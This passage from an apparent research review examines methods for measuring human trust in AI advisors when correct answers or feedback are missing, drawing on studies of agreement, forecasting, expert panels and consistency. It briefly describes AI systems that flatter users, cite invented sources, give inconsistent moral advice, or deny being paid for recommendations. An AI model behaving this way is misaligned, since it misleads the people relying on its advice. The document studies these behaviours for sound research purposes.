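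The finding therefore applies best to subjects on which people hold confident misconceptions, and to questions they know almost nothing about, which unfortunately are often the ones they ask an agent. The nurse might do better to test a new chatbot on medicines she knows before asking it about ones she doesn't, though its accuracy may not carry over.

The findings may not generalise for other reasons too. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. The advisor's errors were planted, and it was instructed to be as persuasive as possible. A chatbot that makes unintended mistakes might defend them less skilfully. Real feedback also tends to be partial. A friend may say that the chatbot is wrong, or a plan based on its advice may fail for reasons unrelated to that advice.

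### When agreement misleads

Agreement is a useful cue to an agent's reliability only if the agent and the participant make unrelated mistakes. They will agree more often than the agent's reliability warrants if it makes the same mistakes as the participant, and less often if it is right where the participant is wrong.

The effect can be large. In the running example, the participant is right on 30 of 50 questions and the agent on 40. If all 10 of the agent's errors fall on questions that she also gets wrong, they agree on 40 questions. If all 10 fall on questions she gets right, they agree on only 20. The agent is 80% reliable in both cases, but it could correct only 10 of her mistakes in the first case and all 20 in the second.

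Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment separated the two properties. The four advisors were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. To achieve this, the researchers controlled how often each advisor agreed with her when she was right and when she was wrong. For a participant who is right on 14 of 20 trials, it works out like this:

| Advisor | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Total agreement | Accuracy |
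|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 13 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 11 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 11 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 9 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate but agreeing advisor agrees with the participant slightly more often when she is wrong than when she is right, so its agreement should make her a little less confident.

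Participants with feedback gave higher trust ratings to the accurate advisors and, to a lesser extent, to the agreeing ones. Participants without feedback gave higher ratings only to the agreeing advisors. Accurate advisors still seemed to influence their behaviour somewhat more, although the evidence was borderline and agreement had a larger effect.

A third experiment kept accuracy and total agreement equal, and varied only whether the advisor tended to agree when participants were sure or when they were unsure. Without feedback, participants trusted the advisor who shared their confident views significantly more than one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence. With feedback, they trusted the advisor who shared their confident views least. These results partly support the idea that people use their own confidence to judge advisors. But this heuristic also implies that participants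 should have had the least trust in the advisor who agreed mainly when they were unsure, and they didn't.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated many people judging one another in this way. Two groups started with opposite biases but were equally accurate. When feedback was rare and the evidence was weak, members came to trust their own group more than the other. With regular feedback, this preference disappeared.

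#### The same trap with an AI

Those advisors had human faces and voices. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found the same tendency with an AI, using predictions about speed dates like those in the experiments by Yin and colleagues.

They began with 20 dates about which most people felt sure and made the same prediction. That majority prediction was right for 14 dates and wrong for 6. The 301 participants each saw one of three models, all of them 70% accurate:

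| Agreement with the majority | Correct on the 14 dates the majority got right | Correct on the 6 dates the majority got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 |
| 40% | 8 | 6 |

Participants then judged ten more dates that people tend to be unsure about. This time all three models made identical predictions. Participants never received feedback, but those who had seen the 100% model followed its advice significantly more than those who had seen the 40% model. They also considered it more accurate, competent and reliable.

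Going by the table, these participants relied least on the model that had corrected all six of the majority's confident mistakes, and most on the model that had repeated them all. An experimenter who assumed that they trusted the more reliable model would have been wrong, because all the models were equally reliable.

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them, but not which predictions had been wrong. From then on, those with the more accurate model relied on it more, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. An overall score, like the stated accuracy figures in other experiments, can therefore stop people from using agreement as a guide, but someone needs the correct answers to calculate it.

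#### Agreement on cases people are unsure about

Agreement doesn't always have this effect. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. The researchers switched between two models that were equally accurate overall but disagreed about some defendants, so that the AI matched a participant's own prediction on nine, five or one of ten hard cases.

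Greater agreement had little effect on how much people later relied on the AI. Without feedback, the middle group switched to its answer somewhat more often than the low group, but the high group switched no more often than the middle group. Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions, again only without feedback. People whose guesses are confirmed may conclude that they are good at the task and don't need help.

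The agreement-in-confidence heuristic could explain why this result differs from Lu and Yin's. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, where disagreement suggests that the model is wrong, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases that people found hard, where disagreement is little evidence of that. Fogliato and colleagues had also told all participants that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it. But the studies differed in too many ways to be sure which of these differences mattered.

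Fogliato and colleagues also changed the payments in the second half of their experiment. Some participants earned 27 cents for every correct prediction, while others earned 36 cents for correctly predicting one outcome and 18 cents for the other. Participants understood the rules, but the payments affected neither their predictions nor their reliance on the AI. This is a further reason to doubt that small bonuses in a laboratory can substitute for the consequences of real mistakes.

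### Varying agreement and reliability separately

If participants get no feedback but still trust the more reliable agent more, they may have recognised its reliability, or they may have liked that it agreed with them. If agreement reflects reliability, relying on agreement is a reasonably good way to recognise the more reliable agent. But the same participants might trust a worse agent just as much if it simply agreed with their opinions. Experimenters can find this out only by varying agreement and reliability independently.

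Lu and Yin's method is easy to copy with an answer key. For each correct answer of a participant's that the agent contradicts, it must also contradict a wrong one on another question. This lowers agreement without changing the agent's score.

Experimenters need to plant errors carefully, because errors on questions that participants find easy will make the agent disagree with them often, while errors on questions that participants also get wrong will look like agreement. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people considered decision aids with human-like errors more useful, accurate and predictable than aids with the opposite errors. Compared with aids that made random errors, those with human-like errors clearly seemed better only in predictability.

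#### What is possible without a key

Without an answer key, the experimenter can't change how often the agent agrees with participants while keeping its reliability constant, because she doesn't know which of their answers are wrong. But she can change its reliability while keeping the rate of agreement constant. If participants answer first, she can count how often the agent agrees with them, then reverse the agent's answer in equal numbers of agreements and disagreements.

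The agent agrees with a participant on 28 of 50 two-option questions and disagrees on 22. The experimenter picks seven questions at random from each group and reverses the agent's answers. The agent still agrees with the participant on 28 questions, but its number of correct answers falls on average from 40 (80%) to about 32 (64%). The experimenter doesn't need to know these figures, only to assume that the agent was right more than half the time in both groups.

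If participants trust the altered agent less, they can't merely be reacting to how often it agrees with them. They might have noticed that it contradicts them on questions they feel sure about, or that its arguments have become worse. But this design also removes much of the evidence they had, so unchanged trust is roughly what one would expect from sensible people.

She can reduce that problem by giving participants many questions on subjects they know fairly well, and by asking how accurate they think the agent is. The most convincing check is still a comparison group that gets feedback, which for the restaurants would mean using old ones whose fate is known. If participants adjust their trust in an agent that makes predictions about old restaurants, but not in one that makes predictions about new ones, lack of feedback is a likely explanation.

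Feedback shows participants how good the agent is, but also how good they are themselves, which affects how much help they want. In the re-arrest study, feedback reduced reliance at every level of agreement. In the low-agreement group, for example, people's final predictions matched the AI's 66% of the time with feedback and 76% without. Comparing a group that gets feedback with one that doesn't therefore mixes several effects. It is safer to compare a good agent with a bad one within each group, then see whether feedback widens the gap, as Jones and colleagues did.

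### Tools that need the user to learn the truth

Some methods for improving people's reliance on AI assume that feedback is available. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) proposes an assistant that adapts to how much its user trusts it. When trust is low, the assistant adds an argument for its answer, and when trust is high, it adds an argument against it so that the user will reconsider.

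The idea was tested with lay people answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Participants worked through 30 problems, saw the correct answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Adapting the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

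The researchers state that they assume both the user and the AI learn the correct answer after every decision. But a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never hear from the patient again. Her trust would then depend more on how often the AI agreed with her, so she might distrust an AI that had been catching her mistakes and trust one that had been repeating them. If she trusts the AI because it makes the same mistakes she does, an argument against its answer could be especially valuable, but these experiments can't show whether she would listen.

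## How can trust be studied on questions with no agreed answer?

A participant might ask an agent whether to take a better-paid job at a company whose ethics she doubts. Nobody can mark the advice right or wrong, but an experimenter can still record whether she follows it and what she thinks of the agent. These measures show how much she relies on or trusts the agent. To judge whether she should, the experimenter needs a standard other than a correct answer.

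### Measuring reliance

Even without correct answers, an experimenter can count how often participants switch to the agent's answer or hand questions over to it. For numerical estimates, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice, which is 0 if a participant keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the agent's.

Suppose a participant guesses that a new restaurant will stay open for 20 months. The agent says 40, and she settles on 30, a weight of 0.5. Whether this was wise depends on how accurate she and the agent are. Let *s* be her typical error and *t* the agent's, and assume that their errors are unrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, then:

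typical error of final estimate = √[(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*²]

best weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

If her own guesses typically miss by 10 months, the results are:

| Agent's typical error | Best weight | Her typical error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.8 | 5.6 months |
| 10 months | 0.5 | 7.1 months |
| 30 months | 0.1 | 15.8 months |

Moving her estimate halfway to the agent's is ideal if the agent is as accurate as she is. If the agent's typical error is 30 months, she would do better to ignore its estimate, and if its typical error is 5 months, she would do slightly better to copy its estimate. The experimenter measures 0.5 in all three cases.

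An average weight can also hide differences between participants. It will be 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the agent's answer, but also if half the participants copy the agent and the rest ignore it. When the advice is close to the first estimate, even a small revision can produce an extreme weight. For example, someone who guesses 20, reads 21 and settles on 25 has a weight of 5. Experimenters should decide in advance how to treat such cases.

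People may use advice that is in front of them but not bother to ask for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates using advice from asking for it in a game where participants make forecasts as city managers. In one part, the advice appears automatically. In another, participants get advice from a personal AI only if they enter a code within a time limit.

Agreement is weaker evidence of reliance than either, because people and AI may respond to the same facts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether language models had influenced forecasts on a public forecasting site. The site's forecasts tended to move in the direction of the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models both moved towards the truth as evidence accumulated, and no link remained once the analysis used the correct answers to adjust for this. An experimenter without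 correct answers can record each participant's estimate immediately before and after the advice, when other news is unlikely to arrive in between.

### Measuring trust itself

Researchers can observe reliance, but most use questionnaires to measure trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the most widely used questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues designed for automation in 2000. The 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them on the questionnaire's 12 statements, seven of which express trust and five distrust.

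The questionnaire's designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the five negative statements and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues found that this single scale fitted the data poorly, while separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

The difference matters for someone with mixed feelings. A participant who answers 6 out of 7 to every statement has a combined score of about 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who answers 4 throughout, even though the first participant both trusts and distrusts the agent strongly. Such a mixture seems likely with moral advice, since a person can find an agent thoughtful and still suspect its motives. However, people sometimes respond differently to negative wording whatever the subject, so the two scales may partly reflect how the statements are phrased.

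Even with a good questionnaire, a study still needs to measure behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI or a human advisor. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the two groups' final donations didn't differ from each other or from those of people who got no advice. When advisors suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans. There is no correct amount to give, so neither the ratings nor the donations show which advisor deserved more trust. The comparison is also less clear because only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human.

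### Waiting for the answer

Some questions will have an answer later, so the experimenter can collect people's decisions now and score them when it arrives. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* with 991 people and six forecasting questions. On 21 November 2023, participants predicted figures such as the dollar's exchange rate with the rouble at the end of December and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month. No one could look up the answers, and no AI could have memorised them.

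Some participants could consult GPT-4 instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for forecasts directly, the well-instructed one was closer to the truth on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 20%, while the other overestimated it by 471%.

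The experimenters had therefore varied the agent's quality before anyone knew the answers. People with the worse assistant were not significantly less accurate than those with the better one. Their average error was 0.64 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.68 for those with the better assistant and 0.89 for the control group. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, the better assistant's users had a lower error than the worse assistant's users (0.40 against 0.47), but the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data.

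Participants may have heard different forecasts in conversation from the ones the assistants gave directly, so the results don't show that people recognised the bad forecasts and ignored them. When asked how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December, the worse assistant overestimated by 46% and the better one underestimated by 4%, yet the worse assistant's users made smaller errors on this question. The study also didn't compare participants' forecasts before and after they consulted the assistant. To learn about trust from such an experiment, researchers would need each participant's first and final forecasts and a record of the advice they received.

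#### One outcome is not enough

Delayed answers let researchers score probabilities, but a single outcome can be misleading. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. Suppose a participant thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening, reads that the agent gives it 70%, and moves to 55%. The move improves the participant's score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't.

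| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Her score at 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Her score at 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the true chance was 70%, she was right to move towards the agent's forecast, but three times out of ten the outcome will make her look wrong.

#### What waiting costs

One drawback is the delay before a question resolves. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, also describes this delay as a difficulty in testing such systems. Researchers can shorten the wait by choosing questions that resolve within weeks, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, but people may trust an agent differently on a currency's value next month than on whether to start a business.

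A prediction market could also serve as a temporary standard. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) recorded the probability implied by market prices alongside the forecasts of 78 people in three-person teams, some with AI and some without. A market price is itself a forecast, so an agent with a more accurate forecast would seem wrong until the event occurs.

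That experiment also grouped the participants who had AI by how they used it. Some adopted its answer with little further thought, some used it to check their own guess, and some reasoned back and forth with it. A researcher can record these styles without knowing any outcomes. But participants chose their own style, so if one style is associated with better forecasts, the reason may be that better forecasters prefer it.

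The right amount of trust in AI forecasts has probably risen since 2023. *AIA Forecaster* reports accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that AI has been forecasting geopolitical events better than humans. But professional forecasters still beat the AI systems in a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Someone who was right to discount a 2023 assistant's forecasts might now be relying too little on its successors, unless she is an excellent forecaster herself.

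Waiting for the answers changes the question less than any other substitute does. Once they arrive, the experimenter can use them as an ordinary answer key to measure whether trust matched the agent's ability.

### Checking advice against written rules

No one can be certain which courses a student should take, but universities have rules about which combinations are allowed. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) used these rules to study trust without having to decide which schedule was best.

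In one study, 157 participants played a student planning a semester with a human advisor in a simulated conversation. The conversation went smoothly for some participants, while for others the advisor failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the version, an AI assistant caught the mistake automatically, the advisor asked the AI to check, or the advisor found the problem in the rule book without any AI. All participants ended up with a valid schedule and had no way to check it themselves.

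People who saw the advisor make a mistake trusted the advisor less on every measure and were less willing to use the same one again. But those who saw the AI catch a mistake didn't rate the AI significantly higher than those who saw it when there was nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human advisor responsible, even when the AI visibly affects the result.

The experiment varied the human's performance but not the AI's, which was right every time it stepped in, so the results can't show whether trust in the AI would depend on how well it performed. The same task could test this if the AI sometimes missed an invalid course or objected to a valid one. Only 109 participants saw the AI, so a small increase in trust could have gone undetected.

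A valid schedule can still be a poor one. The agent might recommend five permitted courses that the student will hate, and a measure based on the rule book would give it a perfect score. Rules are more useful for identifying unreliable agents than for confirming that an agent is good. If an agent often recommends forbidden courses, participants who trust it completely are trusting it too much, even if people disagree about what makes a good education.

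#### Checking the sources

A similar rule applies to disputed political questions, where any source an agent cites should at least exist. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 Americans to rate AI-generated search results on questions such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Some results came with reference links, and the researchers varied whether the links were valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented).

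The links raised people's trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. This applies the three-step test to sourcing, one part of trustworthiness. Trust stayed the same when the researchers made the sourcing worse, so they could tell that the extra trust was unwarranted even without knowing how gun control affects crime.

Participants could click the links, but those who didn't had little way of telling real references from false ones. The result therefore shows that people are vulnerable to false references, not that they would forgive one they had discovered. A working link also doesn't prove that the source supports the agent's claim. An experimenter could have readers check that too, but they may disagree about what a source implies on contested subjects.

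### Scoring advice against a panel

When a question has experts but no agreed answer, the experimenter can ask several of them and keep the full range of their opinions instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose ten radiologists put a child's bone age at between 8 and 10 years. If the agent estimates 13, the experimenter can count following its advice as over-reliance. An estimate within the range, such as 9, is defensible, so the experimenter can leave responses to it unscored.

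Researchers can also use the expert panel's range of answers to vary the agent's trustworthiness. One version might always stay within that range, and another might go outside it in 30% of cases. If participants trust both equally, they have failed to notice advice that no expert on the panel would have given.

For questions with a few possible answers, researchers can score advice by the share of experts who agree with it. If a large panel splits 60–40, the majority answer scores 0.6 and the minority answer 0.4, so no agent can score above 0.6 on that question. The experts themselves would average only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), so their level of agreement with one another is a fairer benchmark for an agent than 1.0.

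Schoenegger and colleagues used a related score to assess their participants' forecasting skill. They asked people to predict the average probability that others in the study would give to an event, then measured how close each prediction was. This score is available as soon as everyone has answered, but it measures how well people know what others think, and a crowd can be wrong about the future.

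Expert panels have the same weakness, because an agent that understands a disease better than the experts will lose points for disagreeing with them. On moral questions, the choice of panel may decide the result, and adding more people to make the panel representative may widen the range of accepted answers until almost nothing counts as bad advice.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the panel before they test any agents and collecting its opinions without showing it the agents' answers. They can also score the agents against several panels. If one agent scores higher than another with doctors from different countries, or with people of opposing politics, the ranking doesn't depend on a single group's views. On medical questions, the scores are an imperfect measure of an agent's ability, while on a question like whether to forgive an unfaithful partner, they show how acceptable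 its advice is to the panel.

### Does the agent contradict itself?

An agent that gives opposite answers to the same moral question can't be a dependable guide, even if nobody knows which answer is right. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several different wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. In these conversations, held in December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

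The researchers then showed these answers to people who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one other person, while in the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger onto the track. Each participant read one answer, attributed either to ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor.

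People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read. In the bridge version, the advice changed which judgement the majority made. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not participants knew it came from a chatbot. Still, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought others would have.

These results come from 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. As planned, the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't correctly identify both the advisor and the advice. Those who remained had evidently paid attention to what they read, so the effect on all 1,851 may well have been smaller.

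Krügel and colleagues judged the agent by its consistency, but their participants couldn't, because none of them saw the contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable moral advice can influence people, but not that people tolerate inconsistency. Influence also doesn't necessarily mean trust. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 participants, found that people who were more afraid of making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by advice, but that this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

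To test whether trust depends on an agent's consistency, an experimenter could give one group an agent that keeps its position when a question is reworded, and another group an agent that often reverses it. Both groups would need to see several pairs of answers, with each pair answering two wordings of the same question. A control group could see only one answer from each pair, which would show how much of any difference in trust came from seeing the contradictions.

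#### A limit on reliability

Contradictions can even limit how reliable an agent could be. Take two-option questions that have a correct answer, even an unknown one, and ask each question twice in different words. Let *k* be the share of questions on which the agent contradicts itself. In each contradictory pair, exactly one answer is right. If every other pair is entirely right, the agent's reliability *r* is as high as it can be, and if every other pair is entirely wrong, it is as low as it can be:

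*k*/2 ≤ *r* ≤ 1 − *k*/2

An agent that contradicts itself on 30% of the restaurants can't be right more than 85% of the time. If participants who have seen its answers believe it is right 95% of the time, they are overestimating it. The experimenter can establish this without waiting years to see which restaurants close.

The formula is far less useful for showing that an agent is good. An agent that predicts that every restaurant will close never contradicts itself, so its reliability could be anything from 0 to 100%. Scoring agents on consistency may also reward them for ignoring important details. Many people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, and an agent that gives the same answer to both may have missed a difference that matters.

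Experimenters can test whether the advice stays the same when only the wording changes and whether it changes when the facts do. The second test is harder because experimenters must decide which facts should matter. Utilitarians, for example, tend to favour sacrificing one person to save several in both versions of the trolley problem, so they wouldn't fault an agent for treating the two alike. Tests that change only the wording are less open to such disagreement. On moral questions, consistency is best understood as a minimum requirement of trustworthiness.

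### Can an agent's integrity be varied?

In Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness, people think someone has integrity if that person seems to follow principles they find acceptable. This suggests comparing agents that differ in honesty or fairness, since neither depends on whether an answer is correct.

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, came close to this, though their task had correct answers. Their 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 dishes with an AI's help, choosing between their own answer and the AI's for each dish. One group saw short, plain explanations. The others saw longer ones that stressed honesty about uncertainty, transparency about how the AI had reached its answer, or fairness in disclosing possible bias. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 dishes in every group.

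The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a participant correctly judged whether she or the AI was the better estimator and also chose the better one. If she and the AI were equally good on a dish, either choice could count. Sometimes participants made a good choice that contradicted their stated belief, such as choosing the AI after indicating that they were better.

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Good choice against stated belief | All good choices |
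|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 32.7% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 28.5% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 30.2% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 21.8% | 77.0% |

The fairness explanations increased appropriate trust by 13 percentage points, but increased good choices by only 2.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from people's beliefs and choices matching more often. This is still worth knowing, since good choices that contradict a person's beliefs may not last, but the practical benefit is smaller than the 13-point increase suggests.

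The honesty explanations, which often began with something like "I think it is important to be honest", raised people's reported trust the most. On a 100-point scale, they raised it by about 8 points in rounds where the AI was wrong and about 3 points in rounds where it was right, although the AI was no more accurate than in the other groups. Without an answer key, the researchers would have had only these ratings and might have concluded that talking about honesty worked best.

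The experiment varied only what the agent said about its integrity. Researchers wrote the explanations, and a dishonest agent could produce the same sentences. To test whether people trust an agent more when it has more integrity, a study would need agents that behave differently. For example, two agents might both recommend products from a company that pays for recommendations, but one would disclose the payment and the other would deny it when asked.

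An experimenter can check whether an agent is honest without knowing which product is best. She knows what instructions the agent received, so she can check whether it describes them truthfully. She can also compare the confidence it reports with the confidence it calculated. But participants need some chance to discover the deception, perhaps by seeing the company's payment records. Otherwise, they can't be blamed for trusting the honest and deceptive agents equally.

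Integrity is part of trustworthiness, but an honest agent can still give bad advice. A participant may trust its motives and still sensibly decline to follow its recommendations.

### Using the participant's own values

When people disagree because their values differ, the experimenter can judge advice by the values of the person receiving it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* does this with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas. Participants first completed a standard questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to match three AI advisors to each person.

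In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who cares more about other people than about achievement, the advisors replied along these lines:

| What the advisor shared with her | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices over all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
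| Decision only | Go to the party | It is good for your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The researchers conclude that people may like to hear an alternative that appeals to their own values.

But two of the three advisors recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, so they divided its supporters. Together they received 60% of the choices, and the 31% to 29% split between them gives no sign that people cared about the reasons. The results would look much the same if participants had ignored the reasons, preferred the favoured option 60% of the time, and picked at random between the two advisors who recommended it. A fourth advisor, sharing neither the decision nor the reasons, would help to show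 whether the reasons mattered. The researchers had written replies of that kind, but each participant saw only three of the four advisors.

#### From asking to handing over

Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job applicants. This time they chose an advisor without seeing what any of the three would say, and could refuse them all. They no longer preferred the advisor that shared only their reasons.

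People rejected every advisor more often when the advisor would have more freedom to act. They did so 12% of the time when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it came from other situations.

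Like other decisions about delegation, these refusals come closer to measuring trust than the choice of whom to ask. But the choices were hypothetical, and no advisor actually sent a message or rejected a job applicant. In an exploratory analysis, people who more strongly preferred one value over its rival were more likely to refuse to consult any advisor (17% in the top third by strength of preference, compared with 5% in the bottom third).

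#### Does this reward flattery?

An agent that matches a person's values may just be telling her what she wants to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* gives some reason for concern, since its participants rated advisors as less manipulative the more the advisors flattered or agreed with them. An experimenter who judges an agent trustworthy because it matches a person's values could therefore count trust in a flatterer as well placed.

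The researchers inferred each participant's decision from the values questionnaire, so the 40% of choices that went to the "opposing" advisor don't necessarily show that people chose an advisor that disagreed with them. For example, a person who values friendship may still want to stay at home before an important presentation, in which case the "opposing" advisor agreed with her.

A better reply is that an experimenter can separate participants' values from what they want at the moment. The experimenter can measure each participant's values in advance, ask which way they are leaning on each dilemma, and select the dilemmas where the two conflict. One agent then supports the leaning and another supports the values. If participants trust the first agent more, they are responding to agreement with what they want at the moment. If they trust the second more, flattery can't easily explain it.

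Even then, the experimenter would measure how well the agent's principles suit the person, which covers integrity in Mayer's sense but not ability. For example, an agent may share all the values of the woman with the job offer and still be wrong about what the company does.
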